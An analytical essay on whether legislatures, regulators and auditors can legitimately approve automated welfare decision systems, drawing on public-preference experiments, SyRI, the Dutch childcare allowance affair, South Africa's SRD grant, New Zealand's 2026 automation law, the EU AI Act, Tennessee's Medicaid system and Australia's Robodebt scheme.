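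Claimants and non-claimants want different trade-offs, and the difference is almost entirely about speed. Claimants gave speed about half the weight that non-claimants gave it, while both groups cared about errors to a similar degree. This is surprising, because claimants are the people who need the money. Dong and colleagues suggest that claimants may have other priorities that outsiders fail to recognise, but they did not establish what those are. Governments, meanwhile, like to advertise speed. Dong and colleagues quote an annual report in which Australia's welfare agency announced that it had processed 1.3 million unemployment claims in 55 days, a volume that normally took two and a half years.

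Dong and colleagues also tested whether each group understood the other by asking about half the participants to answer from the other group's position. In the first study, non-claimants overestimated claimants' willingness to accept the program by 6.4 points, and claimants underestimated non-claimants' by 4.8. For the British study, the researchers added a reward of three pence for every guess within five points of the other group's average. Claimants were then off by 0.9 points, too little to distinguish from chance, but non-claimants still overestimated by 4.2. Non-claimants who had claimed other benefits in the past, knew a claimant or expected to claim soon did not guess detectably better.

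The third study produced the same asymmetry. Non-claimants answering as if they were claimants gave up 0.4 points of accuracy for each point of speed, twice claimants' actual rate of 0.2. Claimants answering as if they were non-claimants gave up 0.3 points, which matched non-claimants' actual rate, although they underestimated how much non-claimants care about errors.

This is a problem for a parliament because most of its members are not on benefits. If they guess as the non-claimants did, they will tend to approve a faster, less accurate system than claimants would choose, even when they sincerely try to imagine what claimants want. A national poll won't correct this error, since most respondents aren't on benefits either. Claimants' preferences need not prevail, because taxpayers also have an interest in the system, and claimants can be outvoted if every citizen has an equal say. But a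 minister can't cite the national average as evidence that claimants agree with him.

Another result from the British study is hard to reconcile with Waldman and Martin's. Dong and colleagues told some participants that claimants unhappy with the program's decision could appeal to public servants. The participants believed this, but their preferences did not change significantly. Perhaps people imagine that an overseer catches a mistake before the claimant is refused, whereas an appeal requires the claimant to act afterward. The two studies differ in too many other ways to be sure.

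*Public perception of accuracy-fairness trade-offs in algorithmic decisions in the United States* (Mourali, Novakowski and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment comparing two kinds of algorithm. An "equal treatment" algorithm ignores protected characteristics such as race, while an "equal impact" algorithm narrows the gaps in how well the system works for different groups, sometimes by giving up accuracy. Support for equal impact fell sharply as the loss of accuracy grew. As with welfare, overall support may hide a difference in opinion between the groups the system serves less well and everyone else.

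### What the answers leave out

Participants in these experiments judged descriptions, and none of them lost a payment. The researchers also told them the error rate. A real claimant may discover an error only when the money doesn't arrive, and the agency may not know how many others are in the same position. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that news reports about people harmed by algorithms increasingly shape public opinion, but their scenarios included no such reports. Their first study also didn't offer a program that was both faster and more accurate than a public servant. They don't claim that public servants make fewer mistakes in practice.

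Short descriptions of a system also tend to leave out what happens after it is introduced. *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025) contains a welfare scenario in which an AI system processes every application and the savings go into benefits and support. In a second version, which continues the story, the agency lays off many of its officials, those who remain can barely check or correct the system's decisions, and so much expertise is lost that returning to human assessment becomes nearly impossible. Approving of the first version doesn't mean approving of the second, even though both describe the same system at different times.

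Neither Starke and Lünich's questionnaire nor Waldman and Martin's asked people why one body rather than another should hold the power to decide. Starke and Lünich asked about voice, fairness and results, while Waldman and Martin let each respondent decide what "legitimate" meant. Stone and Mittelstadt, who cite Waldman and Martin as an example of research on beliefs about legitimacy, object that measuring public support doesn't show which standards people think a decision-maker has met, or whether it has met them.

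This gets worse over time because people stop questioning systems they deal with every day. Stone and Mittelstadt call this "embeddedness" and add that people also start to overlook conduct they might otherwise condemn. A decision system that runs on a platform people already depend on is protected both by its own familiarity and by the platform's. By the same reasoning, the politicians in the EU experiment had an advantage because only their procedure actually existed. Software that had written the budget for ten years might have the same advantage, and its scores could rise without any change in who controlled it or by what right.

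Stone and Mittelstadt still want researchers to measure perceived legitimacy, because it affects people's willingness to use and support a system. The British data fit this, since the more a combination of speed and error put people off the program, the more it lowered their trust in the government that would introduce it (the correlation was 0.77 among claimants and 0.84 among non-claimants). Dong and colleagues warn that people who lose trust may not apply for benefits at all, for fear of being accused of fraud.

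Public disapproval also gives critics some leverage, as in the campaigns against sweatshop labour at Nike and Apple that Stone and Mittelstadt mention. The tenants in the invented country could use it the same way. If a survey found that most of them rejected the agency's ratio of three needless reviews to one missed overpayment, the agency would keep whatever authority it had to set the threshold, but it would have to defend the ratio on grounds other than staffing.

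## When a legislature approves the system

Premise 1 of the minister's argument is that a body entitled to decide approved the system, and an elected parliament satisfies it more easily than any other body. Premise 2 is that approving the system means approving its objective, and whether this is true depends on the text members voted for. Some laws name a goal, such as catching fraud, and leave the method to officials. Others prescribe a method, such as checking applicants' bank accounts. A few only give an agency permission to automate. The law behind the Dutch fraud-detection system SyRI named a goal. The Dutch childcare allowance and a South African grant used prescribed methods, and New Zealand passed a law in May 2026 that gives very broad permission to automate.

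### SyRI: a named goal and a secret model

SyRI, short for System Risk Indication, was a Dutch programme for finding people who might be defrauding the state. Two or more public bodies, such as a city council and the tax authority, could ask the social affairs minister to run it on a particular district. An agency linked the public bodies' files under pseudonyms and compared them with a risk model. Analysts then reviewed the matches, and the public bodies received a "risk report" on anyone who seemed worth investigating.

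The Dutch parliament gave SyRI a statutory basis in 2013, without opposition. The law's stated objective was to prevent and combat the unlawful use of public money in social security and taxation, along with breaches of employment law. The law did not specify the indicators that would make someone a suspect. A government decree of 2014 listed 17 categories of data that SyRI could use, including debts, housing, education and benefits. The Council of State, which advises on legislation, warned that it was hard to think of any personal information the list left out, but the government adopted the decree anyway. Members of parliament could not have considered this warning when they voted on the law, because the decree came later.

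In February 2020, the District Court of The Hague struck down the legislation behind SyRI. Dutch judges may not test an act of parliament against the Dutch constitution, but they may set it aside if it conflicts with a treaty. The court relied on Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life. The judges accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim and that the state could use new technology to pursue it, but they objected that nobody outside the government could check how SyRI did so. The state had refused to disclose the risk model, arguing that people would adjust their behaviour to it, so the judges could not verify the state's account of what kind of software it was. The state also did not notify residents that SyRI had processed their data. It had used SyRI only in so-called problem districts, and because of the secrecy the judges could not rule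 out bias against the people who lived there.

Of these cases, SyRI best supports the minister, because parliament approved its objective in plain words. But "combat fraud" allows almost any choice of whom to suspect, from employers who hide wages to single people on benefits. The indicators determined who came under suspicion, and parliament did not vote on them. Premise 2 is therefore true of SyRI only in a sense too general to show a resident why she was under suspicion.

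### The childcare allowance: one text, two rules

The Dutch childcare allowance covers part of what parents pay for nurseries and childminders, so that they can work. The tax authority pays it in advance and settles the account afterwards. Under a 2005 act on income-dependent benefits, a parent who has received too much must repay all of the excess. The authority also held that a parent who could not prove she had paid all of her childcare costs was not entitled to any allowance.

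Suppose a mother's childcare costs 12,000 euros a year. The allowance covers five-sixths of that, or 10,000 euros, and she owes the nursery the other 2,000. At the end of the year she can prove payments of only 11,500 euros. A proportionate settlement would let her keep five-sixths of 11,500, or 9,583 euros, and she would repay 417. Under the all-or-nothing rule she has to repay the full 10,000, which is 24 times as much, and she has already spent that money on the nursery.

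The Administrative Jurisdiction Division of the Council of State, the highest court for such disputes, upheld this approach for years. On 23 October 2019 it reversed itself, holding that the authority could set the allowance in proportion to the costs a parent had actually paid, and could reclaim less in special circumstances. The judges based this on a new reading of the existing statutes, which parliament had not amended.

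The reversal makes premise 2 harder to defend. If parliament approved the all-or-nothing rule in 2005, the judges were wrong to drop it in 2019. If it did not, the authority ruined families for years by enforcing a decision that parliament never made. A vote settles the wording of a law, but the same wording can allow either 417 or 10,000 euros.

Parliament still shares the blame. In its December 2020 report, *Unprecedented Injustice*, a parliamentary committee of inquiry found that the state had violated fundamental principles of the rule of law. It criticised ministers, the tax authority and the administrative judges, and faulted the legislature for passing laws that left too little room for individual circumstances. The government resigned the following month.

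From 2013 to 2019, the Dutch tax authority used a risk model to choose which applications its staff would check by hand. One of the model's indicators, which parliament had never voted on, was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. In 2020, the Dutch Data Protection Authority found that using this indicator was unlawful and discriminatory.

In *How Algorithmic Systems Automate Inequality*, O'Sullivan (2026) writes that the affair left tens of thousands of families wrongly accused of fraud, and calls it a prime example of a model carrying out a narrow directive to maximise the money recovered. This conflates the model with the recovery rule. The model influenced which families had to produce their receipts, and the rule determined what they owed if a receipt was missing. Without the nationality indicator, the authority would have sent the same ruinous demands to a somewhat different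 set of families. O'Sullivan later acknowledges that software can be statistically fair and still predatory if the policy behind it is punitive.

### South Africa: a prescribed method

South Africa's Social Relief of Distress grant began in May 2020 as emergency support for the poorest adults and now pays 370 rand a month. In April 2022, new regulations moved it from disaster legislation to the Social Assistance Act. Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026), an interview with the legal scholar Mark Gaffley, describes the application process under these regulations. People could apply only online. Software checked their income against bank accounts and government databases, and in many cases the regulations treated its result as final. One test was whether the account had received any deposit, so a loan or money held for a relative could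 count as income.

Parliament passed the Act, but the executive made the regulations. The objective was to help people with insufficient means. The method was unusually explicit for an automated system, which made it easier to challenge in court than SyRI's hidden indicators.

The government had estimated the target group at about 18.3 million people. Gaffley says the grant reached 16 million at the start and 5.6 million by 2022, and he attributes the drop to the new digital procedure. But the April 2022 regulations also lowered the monthly income limit from 595 to 350 rand, which probably explains part of the drop. The government raised the limit to 624 rand that August.

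The Institute for Economic Justice, a think tank, and the campaign group #PayTheGrants went to court in 2023. In January 2025, Judge Leonard Twala of the High Court in Pretoria held several of the regulations unconstitutional and invalid. According to allAfrica's *SRD Grant Battle Reaches Supreme Court of Appeal* (2026), he objected to the online-only application, the flawed bank and database checks, and an appeals process that repeated the same checks. He also ordered the government to raise the grant and the income limit progressively.

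*SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal* (Roberts, 2026) reports the applicants' claims that the databases wrongly exclude people at a rate of 33 per cent and that 99 per cent of appeals fail. If an appeal consults the same database as the first decision, it will usually return the same answer, whether or not that answer is correct. The failure rate of appeals is therefore weak evidence that the first decisions were right, though a government could cite it as proof.

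The Supreme Court of Appeal heard the government's appeal on 25 August 2026. According to allAfrica's *Judges Grill Treasury On SRD Grant*, Gilbert Marcus, for the National Treasury, argued that any reasonable benefit system checks that money goes only to those entitled to it. He added that the High Court had interfered in spending decisions that belong to the elected branches, and that the applicants' demands could cost between 93 and 139 billion rand a year. The judges asked whether people too poor to buy a mobile phone should have to apply online.

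Marcus makes a fair point about the elected branches, but it applies to only half of the ruling. At 370 rand a month, 8.5 million recipients cost about 38 billion rand a year, so a judge whose order might add 93 billion or more comes close to writing a budget, and is also setting numbers without a vote. However, Marcus's estimate varied with how far the grant and the income limit would rise, so it is little help in judging the cost of letting people apply at a counter or of disregarding a one-off gift. Those changes would also cost money because more people would qualify, but the government had always said it meant to help those people.

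The court reserved judgment, and about 8 million people still receive the grant under rules that another court has declared invalid. allAfrica's *Decision On Basic Income Support Delayed Until Court Ruling On SRD Grant* reports that the social development department has finished work on a permanent replacement for the grant, but cannot finalise it until the judges rule.

### New Zealand: permission to automate any decision

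New Zealand used to authorise automation one task at a time. For example, the Ministry of Social Development's *Social Security (Mandatory Reviews) Amendment Bill* (2025) provided for yearly reviews of certain benefits and allowed software to handle parts of them, so members of parliament voting on it could see what the software was for.

Under the Social Security (Modernisation) Amendment Act 2026, as quoted in 1News' *Govt lauds new law allowing AI to make benefit decisions* (2026), the ministry may approve an automated system to "make any decision, exercise any power, comply with any obligation" under any specified provision, with appropriate safeguards. New Zealand Legislation's text of the *Social Security (Modernisation) Amendment Bill* as introduced defines a specified provision as any provision in the legislation that the ministry administers. The definition also covers welfare programmes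 that have no basis in legislation. The bill repeals an earlier subsection that limited automation to a list of subjects. A decision counts as automated when no person is substantially involved in making it.

The bill's objectives include making the welfare system more efficient and effective, and enabling automated decisions with appropriate safeguards. The second restates the method as a goal. A court or a claimant could not determine from either objective whether a given system should prioritize speed over accuracy, or whether it should look for people who are getting too little.

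The main safeguard is a written standard for the ministry's use of automation. The ministry already had to have one and to consult the Privacy Commissioner on it. The bill also requires the ministry to consult the Human Rights Commission, and it sets seven topics the standard must address, including accuracy, discrimination, transparency and human oversight.

This list is sensible, but a standard could "address" accuracy and still allow one wrong decision in five. The ministry must consult the two commissions but need not follow their advice, and it then approves both the standard and the systems that must meet it.

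The ministry has made more specific promises outside the statute. Its benefits service, Work and Income, promises in *Modernising our processes* (2026) to tell people when software has decided something about them and to have a person carry out any review they ask for. It also says that the ministry will use automation for decisions that follow set criteria and need no discretion.

### What the members knew

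Members had very little time to examine any of this, because the bill had its first and third readings on the same day, 29 May 2026. It went through under urgency, which lets the New Zealand parliament skip its usual stages. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Digital welfare dystopia reloading in New Zealand with new robo law* complains that no select committee examined the bill, the public could not make submissions, and the government had blacked out parts of the official impact statement.

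Ministries write disclosure statements to help parliament scrutinise bills. The Ministry of Social Development was fairly candid in its statement, *Social Security (Modernisation) Amendment Bill* (2026). It reported that the Privacy Commissioner's office supported the stronger safeguards but remained concerned about the general power, and that an official committee on legislative design had advised it on the risks of such a broad provision. It had not consulted Māori specifically, although they are overrepresented among people on benefits. An internal panel found that the latest impact analysis only partially met the required standard, because consultation had been limited.

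Two of the ministry's answers on the form are harder to defend. It said that no published inquiry or evaluation was relevant to the bill, three years after an Australian royal commission had reported on Robodebt, an automated scheme that raised unlawful welfare debts. It also said that the bill did not create or amend a power to make decisions with a significant impact on people's rights or interests, although it warned elsewhere in the same document that automated reviews could reduce or stop someone's payments. The second answer is correct only if it makes no difference whether an official or a program exercises the power.

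The New Zealand Government (2026) defends automation by pointing out that the ministry makes millions of decisions a year, many of them simple, and that staff who no longer process forms can spend the time helping people find work. The law does not change the eligibility rules. Social Development Minister Louise Upston expects more consistent decisions, fewer errors and fewer debts from mistaken overpayments. These are real benefits. If a claimant confirms online that nothing has changed, nobody gains from making her wait for a caseworker to process it.

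The Green Party (2026) replies that a program cannot tell whether the rules fit the situation in front of it, or weigh what a refusal will do to a family. Blueprint for Free Speech reports that critics wanted the law to state what automation may and may not be used for. This second criticism is stronger because it applies even if the software works well. Upston promised that automation would handle only straightforward decisions that require no discretion, but the Act covers "any decision" and "any power". The Ministry of Social Development had also acknowledged in its *Regulatory Impact Statement Automated decision making in the welfare system* that it already used automation in some processes containing discretionary decisions.

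Statements of intent can also change quickly. In April 2025, the Ministry of Social Development said it had no plans to use automation to cut benefits or impose sanctions, according to RNZ's *Ministry of Social Development to use basic AI to regrant benefits* (2025). Less than 15 months later, the New Zealand Gazette's *Notice Under the Social Security Act 2018* (2026) announced a system for reviewing two benefits paid to people who look after other people's children. The system renews a payment if the carer confirms that her circumstances are unchanged, and suspends it if she does not reply in time. Officials may not regard this suspension as a sanction, but it still stops the carer's payments.

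The savings figures do not make the objective any clearer. According to the disclosure statement, the wider automation package, which includes the 2025 reviews, will save a net 158 million New Zealand dollars over five years. The only policy in the 2026 bill that saves money, about 20.5 million, concerns children who turn 18. The ministry will now remove them from a caregiver's benefit unless the caregiver confirms that they are still dependent and in education. Some of the savings will come from young people who have left school, for whom the ministry should not be paying. Some may come from caregivers who still qualify but miss the letter. The ministry would want to know how much came from each group if its goal were correct payment, but would not need to know if its goal were savings.

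### Legislatures always delegate

A defender of the New Zealand law can answer that this is normal. No parliament decides how many caseworkers an agency employs, what its forms look like or which spreadsheet it buys. Members lack the time and expertise, and a statute that specified the software would be out of date within a year or two. As Stone and Mittelstadt observed about insurance, a legislature can set the conditions and leave the calculations to others. Authorising automation one task at a time makes every improvement wait for parliamentary time, and the safeguards may differ from one act to the next. A general power puts every system under one standard. Parliament also keeps control, since it can question the minister, read the notices in the Gazette and repeal the power if the ministry abuses it.

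Much of this argument is right. Delegation can satisfy premise 1, because parliament is entitled to authorise the ministry, which then approves the system. But delegation also changes who has to satisfy premise 2. If the ministry picks the objective under a general power, then the ministry has approved it, and the minister can tell a claimant only that parliament let him choose the objective, not that parliament chose it.

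The kind of detail parliament delegates also matters. When the law already fixes the answer, as with an age limit, software changes little about the policy, though Spain's BOSCO program showed that even simple rules can be coded incorrectly. If the law instead lets an official suspend a payment when she thinks it reasonable, she can decide each case individually. To automate that decision, someone has to settle in advance what will count as reasonable for everyone. That person is making policy, and under an open power can do so without a further vote in parliament.

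Parliament could have written this limit into the Act. Since 2017, Germany's general Administrative Procedure Act has allowed fully automated decisions only where another law permits them and the official would have had no discretion or margin of judgement. (A looser German rule for social benefits lets software decide unless something about the case calls for an official.) Upston and her ministry describe much the same limit in public. If they meant to observe it, having it in the Act would not have restricted them further. The best reply is that "discretion" is hard to define, since many benefit rules require an official to be "satisfied" of something, and a strict ban might stop the ministry from automating renewals that everyone wants. Parliament could have addressed this by letting software grant or continue a payment under any provision, and requiring a person to make any decision to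 refuse or stop one on a matter of judgement.

The same bill is full of such detail, so the defender cannot say that it is beneath a legislature. The bill gives people at least 20 working days' notice of a review. If someone on an ordinary benefit fails to respond, the ministry suspends the payment and cancels it after eight weeks, but it must wait two years before cancelling the pensions that the reviews cover. The bill also describes cases in which staff must consider asking for more information before a payment continues, such as when a claimant's declared income has not changed in three years. These are choices about whom to trust and who should bear the consequences of a missed letter. Members may have chosen badly, and an unemployed person might well ask why a pensioner gets thirteen times as long, but because members wrote the choice into the bill, she can find it and hold them accountable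 for it.

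## When a regulator, auditor or watchdog approves the system

In New Zealand, the ministry that runs the software also approves it. Many governments add an outside check. A regulator may test the product, an auditor may examine the spending, and an ombudsman, an official who investigates complaints against public bodies, may look into how staff treated claimants. After a favourable report, a minister can say that someone independent has looked at the system. But premise 2 of the minister's argument requires that whoever approved the system also approved its objective, and most of these bodies don't have the job of approving objectives.

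Britain's National Audit Act 1983 lets the head of the National Audit Office examine whether departments use their money economically, efficiently and effectively, but explicitly gives him no right to question the merits of a policy objective. An auditor with the same powers in the invented country could still help the tenant by reporting that the managers' metric leaves out underpaid families, whom the minister's objective covers. If the minister then changed the objective to saving money, the auditor would no longer have grounds to object.

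The restriction makes sense because nobody elected the auditor. If he replaced the minister's goal with a better one, he would be in the same position as the economist who improved the review system without asking. But if he has to take the goal as given, the minister can't present a clean audit as evidence that the goal is good.

### The AI Act and the stated purpose

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 has a similar gap, except that the developer supplies the goal. The Act places duties on the provider, who develops a system or has it developed, and on the deployer, who uses it. An agency that builds its own software is both. The heaviest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which include AI that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them.

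Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), whether a system is on the high-risk list depends on its intended purpose, which the provider defines. A provider can claim an exemption for a system that performs minor tasks, but not if the system profiles people, and adding a caseworker is not enough to qualify. A tool that flags sickness-benefit claims for possible fraud is high-risk even if a person then decides every flagged claim, because the flag determines who faces delay and scrutiny. Software that allocates limited hours of home care is also high-risk. Systems for tax relief fall outside this category because the Commission doesn't count tax relief as a benefit.

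The provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, use suitable data, keep technical records, make human oversight possible and reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, which depends on the system's intended purpose. The provider must then complete a conformity assessment, which checks the system against these requirements.

Self-assessment is enough for benefit systems under the EU's AI Act. *Article 43*, a page in the European Commission's online guide to the Act, describes the required procedure, called internal control, which does not involve a "notified body" (an accredited outside assessor). Some biometric systems do need one. The provider verifies its own quality management, examines its own technical documentation and checks its own design process, according to the annex reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control*. The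 Commission may later extend outside assessment to benefit systems, after considering how well internal control has worked.

The Commission's examples of high-risk systems include software that scores applicants for social housing or unemployment benefit by predicting "the likelihood of fraud or long-term dependency". Suppose a company builds a system for an employment agency that predicts only dependency. Its stated purpose is to help caseworkers decide on unemployment benefit by identifying applicants who will probably still need it in two years. The company trains the model on 80,000 past claims, checks that the records cover every region and age group, and reports that the predictions are right for 78 per cent of applicants. It gives caseworkers a screen where they can overrule the score. The company concludes that the system meets every requirement, and it may well be correct.

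No one had to explain at any stage why a person who will need help for a long time should find it harder to get. An agency with a different policy could use the same predictions to offer her training in her first week. The 78 per cent figure would be the same under either policy, so it is no reason to prefer one to the other.

The Act prohibits a few purposes, including some kinds of social scoring. Its risk-management rules also require the provider to reduce risks to fundamental rights to an acceptable level, which might lead a conscientious company to abandon the project. But the company that hopes to sell the system decides what is acceptable. The European Commission's *Recital 63* adds that classifying a system as high-risk doesn't imply that its use is lawful under other European or national law. Benefit law and equality law determine whether the agency may turn people away because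 they are likely to need help, and someone would have to bring a case to challenge the practice.

### What the agency must assess

A public body must make its own assessment before it first uses such a system. The European Commission's *Article 27* requires this fundamental rights impact assessment to describe how and how often the body will use the system, which groups of people the use is likely to affect, and what specific harm they may suffer. It must also cover the arrangements for human oversight and complaints. The body then notifies the market surveillance authority, the national regulator that enforces the Act, but the article doesn't require it to wait for permission.

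This gets closer to the purpose than the provider's assessment does. Disabled applicants may be the most likely to receive a high dependency score, and an agency that had to write this down, and what they could lose, might reconsider. But although the agency must describe how it will use the system "in line with its intended purpose", the article doesn't require it to defend that purpose. A legislature that passed a broad power to automate may have left the goal to the ministry, and the ministry may have adopted the wording in the supplier's manual, which the supplier used to test the software, so each can believe that one of the others has judged the goal.

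Neither assessment is compulsory yet. The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but shortly before then the European Union postponed them through an amending regulation known as the Digital Omnibus, saying that technical standards and national authorities were not ready. For systems that decide benefits, the duties now apply from 2 December 2027. The Omnibus left self-assessment in place for these systems. It also lets an agency complete parts of its rights assessment by referring to its existing data protection assessment.

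A system in use before December 2027 generally comes under the rules only once its design changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. An agency that introduces the dependency score in November 2027 and does not significantly change its design could therefore use it for more than two and a half years before the Act required either assessment.

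### Standards bodies and questions of value

The missing standards matter because the Act sets no accuracy figure and no test of bias. It leaves such details to European standards organisations, which are private bodies. Smuha's *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689* explains that a provider who follows the resulting "harmonised" standards is presumed to comply with the Act's requirements. Critics object that committees of technical experts, many of them from industry, will settle questions of value that belong to elected bodies.

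A test for bias illustrates the objection. Take two groups of 1,000 households on the rent allowance. In group A, 200 households are overpaid, and in group B, 50 are. The software finds 80 per cent of the overpaid households in each group, and half of the households it flags turn out to have been paid correctly:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Overpaid households flagged | 160 | 40 |
| Correctly paid households flagged | 160 | 40 |
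| All correctly paid households | 800 | 950 |
| Share of correctly paid households flagged | 20% | 4.2% |

The software passes a standard that requires flags to be equally reliable in both groups, since half of the flags are right in each. It fails badly if the standard instead requires correctly paid families in both groups to face the same risk of a needless review, because one in five of these families gets a letter in group A, compared with about one in 24 in group B. Statistics can't show which requirement is right. A committee that picks the first requirement has decided that group A's families must put up with more needless reviews because more of their neighbours were overpaid, and its choice would apply in all 27 member states.

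Defenders of the system can argue, as usual, that experts should settle the details. They can add that harmonised standards are voluntary, because a provider may show compliance another way, though it then loses the presumption of conformity. The Commission can also issue its own common specifications if the standards fall short.

The better reply is that the rights assessment returns part of the question to a public body. The agency has to name the groups affected and the harm they may suffer, so it ought to report that a correctly paid family in group A is nearly five times as likely to get a letter. It could then move the threshold or refuse to buy the software. This works only if the agency has the figures. Its assessment relies partly on information from the provider, and a provider who followed a standard built on the first requirement may never have calculated the last row of the table.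 The assessment also comes late, after the model has been built and the agency has probably paid for some of it.

### Federal money and Tennessee's Medicaid system

In the United States, much of the outside checking is tied to federal funding. States run Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, and finance it jointly with the federal government. The federal government pays up to 90 per cent of the cost of building a state's Medicaid computer system and up to 75 per cent of the cost of operating it, provided the system meets federal conditions. To certify a new system, federal officials review test results and operating data to see whether it does what the rules and the state's own plans require.

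In 2019, Tennessee introduced an automated eligibility system for TennCare, its Medicaid programme. The National Health Law Program, one of the organisations that sued the state, says in its *Case Explainer* that the consulting firm Deloitte operated the system. Fierce Healthcare's *TennCare violated healthcare rights of Tennessee Medicaid beneficiaries, judge rules* reports the plaintiffs' argument that the system caused thousands of residents to lose coverage, and adds that design faults had led to "erroneous eligibility determinations".

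On 26 August 2024, in A.M.C. v. Smith, a federal judge ruled for the plaintiffs on many of their claims. According to the Network for Public Health Law's summary of the decision, TennCare ended people's coverage without first determining whether they qualified under another Medicaid category, sent misleading notices or failed to send required ones, and denied people the chance to contest its decisions. The Tennessee Justice Center, which represented the plaintiffs, reports that the judge found violations of the Medicaid Act, the Americans with Disabilities Act and the constitutional guarantee of due process.

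Software can work correctly and still lead to the wrong decision if other categories of Medicaid eligibility go unchecked. A mother who has Medicaid as the parent of a young child may lose that ground when the child grows up, yet still qualify because she is disabled. A program that reports she is no longer the parent of a young child is correct, but the law requires the state to check whether she qualifies on other grounds before it cancels her insurance.

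The plaintiffs sued the state, not the federal agency, so the court did not rule on federal certification. But the ruling suggests what a check of the system's functions could miss. A tester can confirm that the software prints a notice within the deadline without noticing that an ordinary reader would misunderstand it, and a test of the software won't reveal that staff refuse to schedule a hearing. The Georgetown University Center for Children and Families' *Federal Judge in Tennessee Sides with Individuals Terminated from Medicaid* (2024) reproduces the opinion's opening sentence, in which the judge wrote that people should not need "luck, perseverance, or zealous lawyering" to get the care the law entitles them to.

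The plaintiffs did not seek damages. According to the opinion of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Tennessee (2024), they asked for, among other things, a notice telling people who had lost coverage that the state had a procedure for claiming past benefits. The judge postponed the decision on remedies and ordered mediation, with a hearing if it failed. The court's *Agreed Order Granting Motion to Alter or Amend the Judgment* (2024) clarified the following month that the August ruling was neither final nor appealable.

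### Robodebt: how the sum worked

Robodebt was the popular name for a scheme that Australia's benefits agency, the Department of Human Services, used to find people it had overpaid. The scheme went back as far as the financial year 2010–11, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), an overview by Australia's financial regulator, APRA. Its main calculation was simple division. Such software would probably not count as AI under the EU's AI Act, which excludes programs that only carry out rules written by people.

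Unemployment benefit in Australia depended on a person's income each fortnight, but the tax office's records showed what each employer had paid the person over a longer period, often a whole year. The software compared those records with the income the person had declared to the department. If they didn't match, the department asked her to explain. If she didn't reply, or no longer had payslips from five years earlier, the software spread the employer's figure evenly over the fortnights and treated the average as what she had earned in each.

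This example uses simplified benefit rates to show how a false debt arises. A woman has no work from July to December and claims 550 dollars a fortnight for 13 fortnights. In January she finds a job and stops claiming. She earns 2,000 dollars a fortnight until June, or 26,000 dollars for the financial year. She has declared everything correctly and owes nothing.

Averaging gives her an income of 26,000 ÷ 26 = 1,000 dollars in every fortnight, including the 13 in which she had no job. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar of income above 100, an income of 1,000 dollars reduces it by

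(1,000 − 100) × 0.5 = 450 dollars.

The software calculates that she was entitled to 100 dollars a fortnight instead of 550, and that she owes 13 × 450 = 5,850 dollars. The department often added a 10 per cent recovery fee, which would bring the bill to 6,435 dollars.

Her yearly income and the arithmetic are both correct, but the calculation wrongly assumes that she earned the money evenly. Averaging does no harm to somebody on a steady wage, but people on unemployment benefit tend to move in and out of work. Averaging can also understate a real overpayment. If she had claimed the full benefit while working and then earned nothing for six months, she would have owed the whole 7,150 dollars, but the software would still have calculated 5,850.

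### The savings and the legal advice

Robodebt was a measure in the 2015 Australian budget, part of a wider package that the government expected to save 1.7 billion Australian dollars over five years. The government had therefore announced a total before the department had worked out the individual debts. In the preface to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme's *Report* (2023), Commissioner Catherine Holmes wrote that public servants went to great lengths to oblige ministers "on a quest for savings", and that there was little interest in whether the scheme was legal.

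The Law Society Journal's *Crude, cruel and unlawful* traces the plan to an internal minute of June 2014, which did not identify legislation as an obstacle. In November, the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, received legal advice that the proposed averaging of income "did not accord with legislation". The law required evidence of what a person had earned in each fortnight for which they were paid benefits, which an average does not provide. The proposal that ministers approved in 2015 still indicated that no new legislation was needed.

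By the end of 2016 the scheme was under heavy public criticism, and the lawyers' work shifted from advising whether it could start to supporting it while it ran. *‘Compromised’ in-house lawyers condemned in robodebt report* (Neilson, 2023) describes how the Department of Social Services' legal team sought advice in September 2017 to justify the averaging that the scheme was already using.

### What the Ombudsman looked at

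Australia's Commonwealth Ombudsman published a report on the scheme in April 2017. His office had examined the letters, online portal, telephone help and the business rules in the software. It found serious faults in how the department communicated with people and recommended improvements. It also noted that the department had not modelled how many debts were likely to be too high.

The report stated that the debts were accurate given the information the department held when it made each decision. This is true of the woman in the example, since the 5,850 dollars followed from the yearly total the department held. But the statement means only that the software divided correctly, and a reader could easily take it to mean that people owed the money.

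The report did not examine whether the law allowed the department to raise a debt from an average. The Canberra Times' *Doubts over robodebt lawfulness should have been obvious* reports the royal commission's finding that doubts about legality should have been obvious to the acting Ombudsman who led the investigation. He did not commission outside legal advice or recommend that anyone obtain it. The commission found that his report gave the scheme a "veneer of legitimacy" by leaving the subject out. Ministers and officials cited the report in the scheme's defence, and averaging continued for another two and a half years.

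The Ombudsman could not have ruled on the savings target, because his powers don't extend to the actions of ministers. But the law does allow him to report that a department's action appears to be unlawful, so he had the power to examine the point on which the whole scheme depended, and he didn't use it. Neither the title nor the official status of his report revealed this omission, so a citizen would have had to read the report closely to notice it. The European rules have a different gap, since a provider can follow them fully without addressing the system's purpose.

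Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* reports that the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviews benefit decisions, struck down the use of averaging in numerous first-tier appeals. Those decisions were not published and did not bind the department in other cases, so it could cancel one person's debt and keep sending letters to others for debts calculated the same way. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) grouped the tribunal with the Ombudsman, the lawyers and the information commissioner as checks that might have stopped the scheme but did not or could not.

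### The end of the scheme

In November 2019 the government announced that it would no longer raise debts solely on the basis of averaging. Days later it conceded in the Federal Court that one such debt was invalid. When a judge of that court approved a class-action settlement in 2021, he said the government had wrongly demanded about 1.76 billion dollars or more from some 433,000 people. It had collected about 751 million dollars from some 381,000 of them. The government refunded the money, cancelled the outstanding debts and paid 112 million dollars in compensation. In September 2025, after new evidence from the royal commission reopened the case, it agreed to pay a further 475 million.

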